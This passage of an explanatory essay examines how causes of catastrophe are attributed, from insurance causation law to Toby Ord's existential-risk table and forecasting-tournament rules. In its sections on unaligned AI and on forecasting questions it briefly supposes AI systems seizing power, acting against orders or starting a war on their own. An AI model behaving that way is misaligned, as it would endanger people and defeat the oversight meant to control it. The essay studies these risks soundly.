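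The court avoided offering a general theory of causation. It quoted the legal scholar Richard Wright, who argues that even a teaspoon of water added to a flood is part of the cause, whatever we think about responsibility, but it disagreed with him that causation is purely a question of fact. The judges said that whether one of very many contributing events counts as a cause "must always depend on the context in which the question is asked". In insurance, the context is what the parties agreed. Both sides knew that an infectious disease was likely to spread beyond a 25-mile circle, and an insurer that wanted to exclude losses also caused by cases elsewhere could have said so in the policy.

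### What would have happened otherwise

To decide how much a business had lost, the court also had to choose an imaginary world to compare with the real one. The insurer Hiscox gave the example of a nail salon that had to close. It wanted to compare the salon's takings with what they would have been if nail salons could stay open but the pandemic and all the other restrictions continued. Few customers would have come, so the loss would have been small. The judges pointed out that Hiscox's logic implied a world in which this was the only nail salon in the country still open, and that it might have done well there because it had no competitors.

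They chose instead to leave out everything that arose from the pandemic. Under the policies' usual method, an insurer starts from the previous year's results and adjusts them for other changes affecting the business. The court allowed adjustments only for changes unconnected with COVID-19. An insurer could therefore pay a salon less because it was already losing customers to a new rival, but not because customers were staying away for fear of the virus.

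This meant overruling a 2010 decision about a hotel in New Orleans. A hurricane had damaged the hotel and the city around it, and the insurer had successfully argued that it did not have to pay for business the hotel would have lost anyway because of the damage to the city. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its ruling, George Leggatt had been one of the arbitrators in that dispute and Nicholas Hamblen the judge who heard the appeal. As Lord Leggatt and Lord Hamblen, they wrote the main judgment in 2021 and concluded that the earlier decision was wrong.

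The FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023) reports that by March 2023 insurers had paid £1.41 billion to settle 36,904 claims, or about £38,000 each, plus £295 million in interim payments on another 1,074. The FCA had earlier described £1.5 billion of payments as a direct result of the test case. Not all of that money depended on the causal question, since the court also had to decide what phrases such as "restrictions imposed" meant. But under the disease clauses, most policyholders would have received nothing if the court had accepted the insurers' but-for test.

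The ruling did not make every contributing cause enough for a claim. In February 2021, construction workers in Exeter found an unexploded bomb that German forces had dropped in 1942. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Court of Appeal finds an historic act of war was "a" cause* (2024), a controlled detonation damaged university halls of residence, and the university's insurance policy excluded damage from war. A report of the case by the barrister Eileen O'Grady says the Court of Appeal considered the COVID-19 judgment and agreed with the trial judge that dropping the bomb and detonating it 79 years later were causes of about equal weight. Since the policy excluded one of them, the university's claim failed under the rule from *Wayne Tank*.

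### American rules for mixed causes

American courts also look for the dominant cause, under a rule called "efficient proximate cause". The best-known statement of the rule is the Supreme Court of California's *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1989). In 1978 Jack and Rita Garvey noticed that an extension was pulling away from their house. Their "all risk" policy covered any physical loss that it did not exclude. It excluded earth movement but not careless building work, and there was evidence of both.

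The trial judge reasoned that careless building was at least one proximate cause, so the insurer had to pay. A jury then awarded the Garveys $47,000 in benefits and general damages, and $1 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of California rejected the judge's rule, reasoning that almost any loss has some covered cause in its history, so exclusions would mean nothing and ordinary customers would pay for the extra cover through higher premiums. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether earth movement or careless building had been the predominant cause.

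California also has a statute that, read literally, excludes any loss that would not have happened without an excluded peril. The state's Supreme Court refused to read it that way in 1963, in a case where a builder's badly installed sewer pipe burst and soaked the ground until it sank. The policy excluded subsidence, and without the subsidence there would have been no damage. But the court thought it absurd to deny coverage for that reason alone if the builder's negligence was the real cause.

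The meaning of "efficient" is not always clear. PropertyCasualty360's *Legal history of concurrent causation and efficient proximate cause* (2025) defines the efficient proximate cause as the one that sets the others in motion. The court in *Garvey* preferred the word "predominating" because it feared that people would take a "moving" cause to mean the trigger. The two definitions can identify different causes, as when a small leak sets off a landslide on a hillside that was ready to give way. Judges can also disagree about which cause predominated even when they agree on the facts. In a 1973 case, a man filed down the trigger of his pistol so that it fired at a touch, then drove over rough ground with the gun in his hand while hunting, and it went off and injured his passenger. The court doubted that either the filing or the driving was the main cause, but in *Garvey* Justice Kaufman wrote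 that the driving was.

Insurers responded to such rulings by rewriting their policies. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anticoncurrent causation clauses* explains that the new clauses ruled out coverage if an excluded cause played any part in the loss. Law360's *Concurrent Causation Is Key In Texas Storm Insurance Suits* (2021) gives the typical wording, under which the policy does not cover an excluded peril "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence".

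Hurricane Katrina tested these clauses in 2005. LexPlug's *Leonard v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* describes a Mississippi couple whose policy covered wind but not flood, and whose ground floor was under water after a 17-foot storm surge. In a passage that the law firm Anderson Kill quotes, the trial court worried that under such a clause a family whose roof blew off could "recover nothing" if an inch of water came in at the same time. But in 2007 the federal appeals court held that the policy still covered damage caused by wind alone, though not damage caused by wind and water together, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Supreme Court Upholds Anti-Concurrent-Causation Clauses in Property Policies* (2015). So the family would still be paid for the roof. The Texas Supreme Court took the same approach. A California appeal court, however, held in *Howell v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1990)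 that an insurer cannot use its contract to avoid paying when a covered peril is the efficient proximate cause.

Suppose wind and flood together bring down a wall, and the policy covers wind but excludes flood. How much the insurer owes depends on which causation rule applies.

| Rule | Wind was the main cause | Both mattered equally | Flood was the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any covered cause is enough (the trial judge in *Garvey*) | Full payment | Full payment | Full payment |
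| The predominant cause decides (California) | Full payment | Unclear | Nothing |
| The dominant cause decides, and an exclusion wins a tie (England) | Full payment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Any excluded cause defeats the claim (anti-concurrent causation clause) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Courts can choose between these rules because they have a contract to interpret, along with any statute that limits its terms. The contract specifies which perils to consider, and where its wording leaves a gap, courts can ask what an insurer and a customer would reasonably have meant. A list of global risks has no agreed terms, so its compiler has to write them, much as legislators do when they draft laws on AI harm.

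The choice would affect whether the war that grew out of an AI race is classified under "AI". If that heading covered only catastrophes that AI had made inevitable in the ordinary course of events, the war would probably not qualify, because a race that raises the risk of war from 1% to 4% still usually ends without one. If it covered every catastrophe to which AI had contributed "in any sequence", the war would qualify, but as AI spreads, almost every other catastrophe would too.

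## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

A table in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is probably the best-known ranking of global dangers by cause. It covers only existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. These include extinction, as well as a collapse of civilization or a dystopia from which people never recover. For each danger, Ord gives his best guess at the chance that it will cause such a catastrophe within 100 years.

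| Danger | Chance | In per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI with goals that people did not intend) | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
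| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The rows add up to about 19%, or a little under 18% after allowing for cases in which two independent dangers would both have struck. Ord's rounded total is close to both figures, which suggests he meant each possible catastrophe to go in only one row. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he described an existential risk as a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its potential. That is close to sorting catastrophes by trigger, but one that involves two of the listed risks could still go in either row.

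### What the rows contain

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) explains the table's vaguer headings. "Other environmental damage" covers overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and biodiversity loss. The "other dangers" are dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. These and the unforeseen dangers together make up more than 5 percentage points of risk, over fifty times as much as nuclear war. Aird noticed that these estimates did not match what people were working on. At the time, the careers organization 80,000 Hours recommended working on seven problems, including nuclear security and climate change, but none of the specific dangers in the "other" row.

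Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the AI figure has two parts: a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity will lose control of its future if they do. Engineered pandemics include biological warfare, attacks by terrorists or cults, and accidents with pathogens that researchers have made more dangerous.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that could be the last day a mission to deflect it could have worked.

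The estimates also account for how Ord expects people to respond to each danger. If humanity kept mostly ignoring these dangers, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He halves it because he expects people to act, above all on AI and engineered pandemics, once the power of those technologies is impossible to ignore. A small number in the table can mean either that a danger is weak or that Ord expects someone to deal with it.

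In the caption, Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. AI could be from about 3% to 30% and engineered pandemics from 1% to 10%, so their order could be reversed. Nuclear war would reach 0.3% at most and remain below both. Aird found a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. If the errors could be tenfold, nuclear war and AI could both be at 1%, and the table would be little guide to their order.

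### Great-power war, which has no row

War between great powers is missing from the table, though Ord takes it very seriously. He treats it as a risk factor. He got the idea partly from the Global Burden of Disease study, with its separate ledgers for causes and risk factors. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls the opposite, anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely, a security factor. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Ord's measure of a factor's contribution is

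total existential risk with the factor at its present level − total existential risk with the factor at its minimum

This is the numerator in the formula for the attributable share. In the example of the AI race and the nuclear arsenals, the race contributes 3 percentage points and the arsenals 4.

Ord applies the measure to great-power war by imagining a button that guarantees no such war this century. He counts cold wars as well as shooting wars. Countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and he guesses that total existential risk would fall by about a tenth. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. A row for great-power war would come fifth in the table, well ahead of nuclear war and climate change.

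But adding a row for great-power war would count some catastrophes twice, because its 1.7 points are already included in other rows. Even if every catastrophe in the nuclear row grew out of a great-power war, that would account for only 0.1 of those points. The other 1.6 must belong to rows such as AI and engineered pandemics, where rivalry leads governments to take risks they would otherwise avoid. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, contributions overlap, so removing one cause changes how much removing the next would achieve.

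Ord thinks the usual way of dividing up the risks affects whom people admire. An effective altruist who meets someone working on asteroids thinks this person is tackling the real problem, but may not see a specialist in US–China relations as a colleague. By Ord's figures, great-power war contributes over ten thousand times as much risk as asteroids and comets.

Ord also calls the idea of a risk factor dangerous. Almost anything people already care about, such as better education, affects existential risk somehow, so they could use the idea to justify carrying on as before. Even a large factor may be a poor choice to work on if millions of people already do. He is also sceptical of stories in which two separate disasters combine to do what neither could do alone. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, unless one makes the other more likely. This is a good objection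 to worrying about an eruption and a war in the same month, but it has much less force when the first event helps cause the second, as the AI race does in the war example.

The lack of a row for great-power war matters if the table is used to allocate money. Under the "Principle of Proportionality" in *The Precipice*, the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to how much each contributes to the total, if all are equally easy to reduce or nobody knows which is easiest. Applying it to the table's rows would give AI about 53 cents of every dollar, engineered pandemics about 18 cents and nuclear war half a cent, with nothing set aside specifically for preventing great-power war.

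*A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a competition to find weaknesses in influential texts, objects that the principle's original source offers it only as a conjecture, without proof. The four also doubt that the dangers are equally tractable, since scientists understand pandemics much better than they understand how to align AI. They also object that the book gives no method for combining a danger's direct risk with its effect as a risk factor. One person could therefore rank AI first because its probability is highest, while another ranks nuclear war first because it could come soon and leave humanity weaker. Ord's measure partly solves this by putting risks and risk factors in the same unit. A funder would need a second column in the table, showing how far the total risk would fall if each danger disappeared. Ord has offered rough figures of this kind for great-power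 war and climate change, and he puts climate change at between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor.

### Three routes from rivalry to catastrophe

Ord's figure of a tenth is a guess about the total. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh, tried to build up a figure from its parts. He considered the United States, China, India and Russia, and put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%.

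Tension between the great powers can raise the risk even without a war, because it makes it harder for them to cooperate against other dangers and pushes them to develop risky weapons faster. Clare gives the example of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the US and Russia reportedly held up. But tension might also reduce risk. Rival countries adopt different policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake, and they may invest more in defences. Clare was too unsure of the net effect to estimate it, so he left it out of his model.

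The war itself could also cause a catastrophe, whether fought with nuclear weapons or with something worse. He thinks a large nuclear exchange would have perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. For future weapons, he multiplies the probabilities that someone invents them, that someone uses them, and that their use leads to an existential catastrophe. He puts the chance of use at 30–70% if there is a great-power war and 5–30% if there is not.

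The last route is through the war's aftermath, when the winner might impose its values on the world for ever or a second disaster might strike before the survivors recover. Clare puts the chance of each at around 1 in 10,000, even if a war happens.

His total is 1–2% by 2100, and more than 99% of it comes from future weapons. He says he finds it hard to imagine what they would be, but his candidates include military AI and biotechnology. In Ord's table, a catastrophe involving such weapons would presumably go under AI, engineered pandemics or unforeseen dangers. Hardly any of the 1–2% would go under nuclear war, the row most readers would check for the risk of great-power war.

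Clare notes that his total is close to Ord's tenth. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures largely cover different routes. Ord explained his by cooperation and weapons-building, which belong largely to the route Clare left out, while Clare's comes almost entirely from the use of new weapons. If each is right about the part he had in mind, great-power conflict contributes more than either of them says. Clare expects some of his numbers to change by a factor of ten. He also reports that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model, partly because it leaves out feedback between new weapons and tension.

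### What counts as "unaligned AI"

The largest row is also the hardest to interpret. Aird separates five kinds of AI catastrophe:

1. An AI system does not even try to follow its operators' instructions or values, and perhaps seizes power.
2. A system tries to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
3. A system does what its operators want, and the operators are malicious or hungry for power.
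4. A system follows the values that humanity believes it has, which turn out not to be its true values or the ones it ought to have.
5. A system with no goals of its own does damage as a side effect of its normal use, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord's chapter is mostly about the first kind. He calls an AI system seizing control the most plausible existential risk from AI, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. Aird could not tell which of the five kinds Ord's 1 in 10 estimate was meant to include, and saw three possible readings.

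If the figure covers all five kinds, AI as a whole ranks first in the table, but an AI system seizing power might not. That scenario would rank below engineered pandemics if it made up less than a third of the AI figure. The AI row would also include nuclear wars set off by AI, so the nuclear row would understate the danger from nuclear weapons unless Ord counted those wars in both rows.

The ranking can be taken at face value if the figure covers only some of the kinds of risk and the rest are negligible. Aird doubts that Ord thought the rest were negligible, since the table includes a danger with odds of one in a billion.

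On the remaining reading, the 1 in 10 figure covers only some of the kinds, and the others matter but have no estimate. AI's lead is then larger than the table shows. Aird tentatively thinks that each of the first four kinds may contribute substantially, and that none outweighs the other three together. If the 1 in 10 is for the first kind alone, his view implies a risk of at least 20% from AI, which is more than Ord's total for all dangers.

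Ord said in the interview that he got to 10% by asking whether people would build something more intelligent than humanity and then lose control of the future. Ordinary software that makes a nuclear crisis worse does not fit that description, so the figure probably leaves out Aird's fifth kind.

Which row such a war belongs in makes little difference to Ord's ranking, because he thinks few nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, he says that one reason he did not rate nuclear war higher was that scientists knew of no way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction. A war that killed billions of people would not count in any row if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The choice of row could matter a great deal in a table of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which is the threshold used in the next case's forecasting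 questions.

### One category or many

Rafael Harth argued in 2020 that dividing existential risk by cause is a mistake, because existential risk is the probability of a set of outcomes that are defined without reference to their causes. He imagines that nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilization, after which an extremist group ends the world with an engineered virus. He thinks it matters how much nuclear weapons and bioterrorism each contributed, but that the question of which to blame is unimportant and has no definite answer. He concludes that instead of asking whether climate change is an existential risk, people should ask whether it contributes to existential risk, which covers every indirect effect.

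One commenter replied that science works by isolating factors, and that direct effects are much easier to reason about. He added that a climate policy could raise total risk if it slowed economic growth and left societies less able to cope with losses of every kind. Harth answered that this example supported his own view, because someone who looked only at "existential risk from climate change" would see that risk fall and miss the increase elsewhere. Under his framing, people can still study one factor at a time, but they have to count all of its effects. The commenter was not persuaded, and said that anyone who claims to see more than 50 years ahead without ignoring some effects is deluding himself.

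Harth is right about what a decision should depend on, and the commenter is right that nobody can measure all of it. But a rough guess that includes the indirect effects of great-power war is better than an estimate that leaves them out, because by Ord's estimate they account for nearly all of the risk such a war contributes. Harth goes too far in saying that it doesn't matter which heading a catastrophe is filed under. Contributions overlap and can't be added, so a total like Ord's 1 in 6 requires a rule that counts each catastrophe under only one heading.

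*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a short forum post, questions Ord's distinction on different grounds ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). If a war makes a catastrophic pandemic more likely, then learning that a catastrophic pandemic has occurred also makes it more likely that there has been a war. P(X given Y) > P(X) exactly when P(Y given X) > P(Y), since both mean that X and Y occur together more often than chance would predict. So a rise in probability cannot show which is the risk and which is the factor. The order of events cannot show this either. If a pandemic devastates humanity and a war then destroys civilization, the war came last, yet people usually call pandemics risks and wars risk factors.

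A commenter answered that the label depends on what a person is working on. Someone in biosecurity treats great-power conflict as an outside influence, and someone trying to keep peace between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism the same way. The commenter added that causation is about what one can manipulate. Ord's measure avoids the symmetry because it estimates what would happen if somebody changed the factor. For example, sales of fallout shelters probably rise when war is likely, but banning the shelters would not prevent a war.

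### What Ord has revised

Four years after the book, Ord revisited the four best-known rows. He gave no new numbers, saying that the old ones were rounded and that "none of them have moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. In the book he had called a war between great powers this decade almost unthinkable. Since then Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major nuclear treaty between the US and Russia was due to expire in 2026 with no replacement in sight, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. He counted all of this under nuclear war. By his own measure of a risk factor, worse relations between the great powers should also raise the risks listed for AI and engineered pandemics.

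Ord thought some changes had raised the risk from AI and others had lowered it. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the world's largest companies were now racing each other. The leading systems had become language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario behind his 1 in 10 estimate no longer applied directly. But he expected people to turn language models into powerful agents. Companies have since done this, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring than it was in 2024.

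The news on pandemics was also mixed. Scientists had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year, faster than the couple of years or more that experts had expected, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord also warned that language models could teach people how to make and release new pathogens. He discussed this risk under pandemics, where the pathogen would come at the end of the chain of events and AI near the start.

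## Forecasting questions about what will cause a catastrophe

Ord could decide alone which row of his table a catastrophe belonged in, but when many people forecast the same danger, they need a written rule for assigning its cause. Without one, they may be estimating different events, and nobody can tell afterwards who was right.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants how likely various dangers were to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone by 2100. Some of the categories overlapped. The median estimate for extinction was 4% from all wars, including civil wars, and 1% from all nuclear wars. Since every nuclear war is a war, the 1% is presumably part of the 4%. Nuclear terrorism was a third category, at 0.03%, and a terrorist bomb that provoked a nuclear war could be counted in all three. Adding the estimates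 together would therefore count some risks more than once.

### The one-year rule

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams that wrote up their arguments and tried to persuade each other. Because forecasts for distant years such as 2100 couldn't be scored soon enough to award prizes, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say about those years.

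The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. Its nuclear questions were about "incidents involving nuclear weapons". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the organizers avoided the phrase "nuclear war" to prevent arguments about what counts as a war and to include terrorist attacks.

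For a catastrophe to count, nuclear weapons had to be the "direct or proximate cause" of the deaths. By this the organizers meant a but-for test with a time limit, rather than the trigger, or the dominant cause that English judges look for. The event must have been impossible or extremely unlikely without the "substantial involvement" of nuclear weapons in the preceding year. They suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work; if the catastrophe would have been about as likely anyway, the weapons were not a proximate cause. A panel of experts would settle any case on which reasonable people disagreed.

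Deaths from a nuclear winter also count, which probably raised the forecasts considerably. Many participants thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a great many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, so a rule limited to blast, burns and radiation would have produced a lower figure. Because people would go on starving for years after the explosions, including these deaths also means that the one-year limit has to be counted back from the start of the catastrophe, not from each death.

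The AI questions had the same rule, with AI in place of nuclear weapons. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) repeats the rule for later interviews about extinction, counting AI as the cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the previous year.

The organizers handled pathogens differently. In the main tournament, participants forecast whether a pathogen would "be the cause of death" of more than 1% of humanity within five years, with separate questions for engineered and natural pathogens. The organizers left out the 10% and extinction versions because they feared that discussing them would spread dangerous ideas. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they instead asked those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, where participants didn't have to write down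 their reasons.

One of the smaller pathogen questions asked participants to forecast how many times a pathogen escaping from a laboratory would kill at least 1,000 people. Unusually, it allowed for doubt about the cause. Since the origin of an outbreak may never be certain, a panel would estimate the chance that it began in a laboratory, and an outbreak with a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event. This avoids forcing a yes or no on an event like COVID-19. But the fraction measures how sure the panel is about what happened, so it would not help with a war that everyone agrees had two causes.

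### Rules on Metaculus and Manifold

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities. In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, users assume that the world's population falls by at least 10% within five years and estimate the chance that each of several dangers will be responsible. AI counts as the cause only if the catastrophe results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

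A catastrophe can have at most one principal cause, so the shares for all the dangers should add up to 100% or less. In one set of readings, they were 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 21% for other causes, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and geoengineering, and 3% for nanotechnology. That makes 105% before adding anything for engineered pathogens. Different people answer each question, so perhaps no individual's estimates added up to more than 100%. The word "principally" is also hard to apply when two causes matter about equally, a problem Californian judges have with "predominating".

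Manifold is a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money. Any user can write a question, and whoever writes it usually judges the outcome, so the rules vary widely. Under several of them, the outcome depends on how far humans were in charge.

Under *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, the incident must be a direct consequence of the AI's "decisions, actions or output" and one that would not have happened without AI. The system must be fairly advanced, so an ordinary software bug does not count. A weapon that AI helped people design does not count either if the AI had no part in the decisions that led to the disaster. In another series of questions, about disasters before 2029, the AI must have acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and not on an authorized person's orders.

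*Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths has a stricter rule. It excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool, with war as its example, and cases in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. If a company had published warnings about its own system, a disaster caused by that system would therefore not count, which is an odd result for anyone worried about AI companies.

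The most elaborate rule is for *If AI wipes out humanity*, a market on which organization would be to blame for human extinction. The answer is the developer of the AI system "most causally responsible". If another AI built that system, the answer is whoever made the last human-designed system in the chain. If several systems caused extinction together, the answer is every organization whose system was a necessary contributor. The market therefore uses a dominant cause, an underlying cause or a but-for test, depending on the kind of chain. The but-for test would fail, as it does for the two huntsmen, if either of two AI systems would have been enough to kill everyone, because neither would then be necessary.

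A question about AI systems getting out of control can reasonably exclude disasters caused by systems that obey their users, but the resulting probability is misleading when quoted as "the risk of an AI disaster". Manifold users once gave a higher probability to a disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion of damage than to one with 100,000 deaths. The question about the larger disaster included people misusing AI and purely economic damage, while the other counted only disasters caused by the AI itself.

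### Three chains under each rule

In the first of three test cases, an AI early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles. A president orders a launch, and the resulting war and famine kill 30% of humanity. The tournament's organizers excluded accidental detonations of nuclear weapons, which they distinguished from deliberate launches on a false alarm. A deliberate launch of this kind was the danger in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false.

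The next chain starts with a pandemic that kills 8% of humanity and then dies out. It leaves two large countries poor and unstable. Three years later they fight a war that would not have happened without the pandemic, and conventional weapons and hunger kill another 8%.

In the last chain, an AI arms race begins ten years before a nuclear war and makes the war much more likely. The table has two versions of this chain. In one, the race is still going on when the war breaks out. In the other, a treaty ends the race and dismantles the systems three years before the war, but the hostility remains.

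| Rule | False AI warning, then nuclear war | Pandemic, then conventional war | AI race still running at the time of the nuclear war | AI race over three years before the nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tournament: AI | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Tournament: pathogens (assuming the same one-year test) | No | No | No | No |
| Metaculus: AI as the principal cause | Unclear | No | Probably not | No |
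| Manifold: direct consequence of AI's decisions or output | Yes, if the system is advanced enough | No | No | No |
| Manifold: AI acts badly and not on orders | Probably | No | No | No |
| Manifold: rogue AI | No, because a person ordered the launch | No | No | No |
| Metaculus: population falls 10% for any reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the tournament's rules, the war that began with a false warning counts twice, once for nuclear weapons and once for AI. Counting it twice is correct because both were necessary causes of the war.

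The pandemic and the war together killed 16% of humanity within five years, but they count under no cause because neither killed 10% alone. The war's deaths can't be added to the pathogen's because the pathogen's involvement ended too long before the war. If the war had broken out eight months after the last infections, all 16% would have counted as deaths from the pathogen. If the war had been nuclear and had killed 11%, it would have counted only under nuclear weapons, with no record that a pandemic led to it.

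An arms race that started ten years ago can still qualify if AI was substantially involved in the final year, because the window does not depend on when a cause began. The organizers' check is to imagine that every military AI system had stopped working a year before the war. If the two sides were afraid of being disarmed by those systems, war would then have been much less likely, so AI was a proximate cause. The table lists this case as "probably" because a strict panel might object that fear of AI is not the same as the involvement of AI. If a treaty has ended the race and the same hostility still leads to the same war, none of it is attributed to AI.

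The one-year window is a simple way to stop the but-for test from counting causes as remote as the discovery of uranium. It also makes outcomes easier to judge, since a panel can agree more readily on what happened last year than on what shaped a decade. But it favours fast causes. A danger that works by leaving countries poorer, angrier or worse governed will usually have had its effect more than a year before the catastrophe, so its estimated probability will understate the value of preventing it.

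Participants seem to have used the freedom to count wars started by AI in both the AI and the nuclear figures, though nobody knows how much these wars add to either. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists nuclear weapons among the ways teams thought AI could cause a catastrophe. One team imagined a military cyberweapon that learned to take over control systems and started a war on its own. Another thought that armies would put AI into their strategic planning without understanding it. Forecasters on the nuclear questions listed the effect of advanced AI among their main uncertainties.

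Questions about engineered pathogens may have the same problem. Williams notes that the biorisk experts gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters for a pathogen killing a large share of humanity, but similar estimates for laboratory escapes and attacks with biological weapons. She suggests that some of the experts may have been thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen, a scenario that no separate question covered.

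### The parts and the total

These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the four | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

The total risk of catastrophe is about 1.1 percentage points higher than the sum of the risks from the four dangers, and the total risk of extinction is about twice the corresponding sum. If the four dangers were independent, the gap for catastrophe would be a little wider, because their combined risk would be only 7.8%.

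The difference between the superforecasters' total and the sum of the listed causes may not equal their estimate for everything not on the list, which could include conventional war, climate change and technologies nobody has thought of yet. Chains like the pandemic and the war would widen the difference, because they add to the total without adding to any of the parts, provided that the total covers deaths from all causes together. Chains that count twice, like the false warning, would narrow it by raising the sum. The two effects could be large and nearly cancel out, and the table would not show it.

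The gap can also come from arithmetic alone, because the medians for separate dangers need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters consider three dangers, and each gives 9% to a different danger and 1% to each of the other two. Every forecaster's total is 11%, but the median for each danger is 1%, so the medians add up to only 3% even though nobody has left anything out. The medians can also add up to more than the total. If each forecaster gives 5% to two of the dangers and 0% to the third, and each gives 0% to a different one, everyone's total is 10% but the medians add up to 15%.

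This effect is probably stronger for extinction, where people disagree by factors of a hundred or more, and it could account for much of the larger gap there. How the organizers collected the figures may also have played a part. The medians for AI and nuclear weapons come from 88 superforecasters after months of discussion, while the pathogen figures are sums of two medians from the survey after the tournament, which 73 superforecasters completed. Someone asked for the chance of human extinction from any cause may also choose a round number such as 1%.

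Among the experts, the difference had the opposite sign. AI experts gave 12% for an AI catastrophe, nuclear experts 8% for a nuclear one, and biorisk experts 3.85% for one caused by pathogens. These add up to almost 24%, but the median for the total among all experts was 20%. The three figures come from different groups, each of which may be especially concerned about its own subject.

The superforecasters' gap therefore doesn't measure unknown dangers, and it isn't evidence for or against disasters that combine. To learn more, researchers would have to compare each forecaster's total with the sum of that person's estimates for individual causes, and ask separately about "anything else" and about particular chains of events. A conditional question would avoid some of the difficulty. In the institute's later study of AI-enabled epidemics, for example, experts estimated the risk of an epidemic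 with and without certain AI abilities.

### Why the ranking changes

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often they expected one to become the other. The result is 18% for AI, about 2% for nuclear weapons and under 1% for pathogens. (The ratios are only rough, because they too are made from medians.)

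Participants' reasons fit this pattern. They said that a war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and would not target people on remote islands or in the Arctic. Many similarly said that AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes. But others made two arguments about AI that don't apply to missiles. They said an advanced AI system could invent new means of killing, or could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing something else.

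The attribution rule did not cause the reversal, since it was the same for both outcomes, but it could easily have changed the order for catastrophe. Suppose the superforecasters had counted all wars set off by AI under nuclear weapons and none under AI. If those wars made up just under a quarter of the nuclear figure, moving them to the AI row would bring both figures to about 3.1%. In reality, some of these wars are already counted in both rows, so the effect of moving them is unknown. Nuclear weapons' lead over AI, 4% to 2.13%, is too small to show which danger is larger when the two categories overlap this much.

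The AI and nuclear experts' median forecasts put AI risk above nuclear risk for both catastrophe (12% to 8%) and extinction (3% to 0.55%).

### Forecasts since 2022

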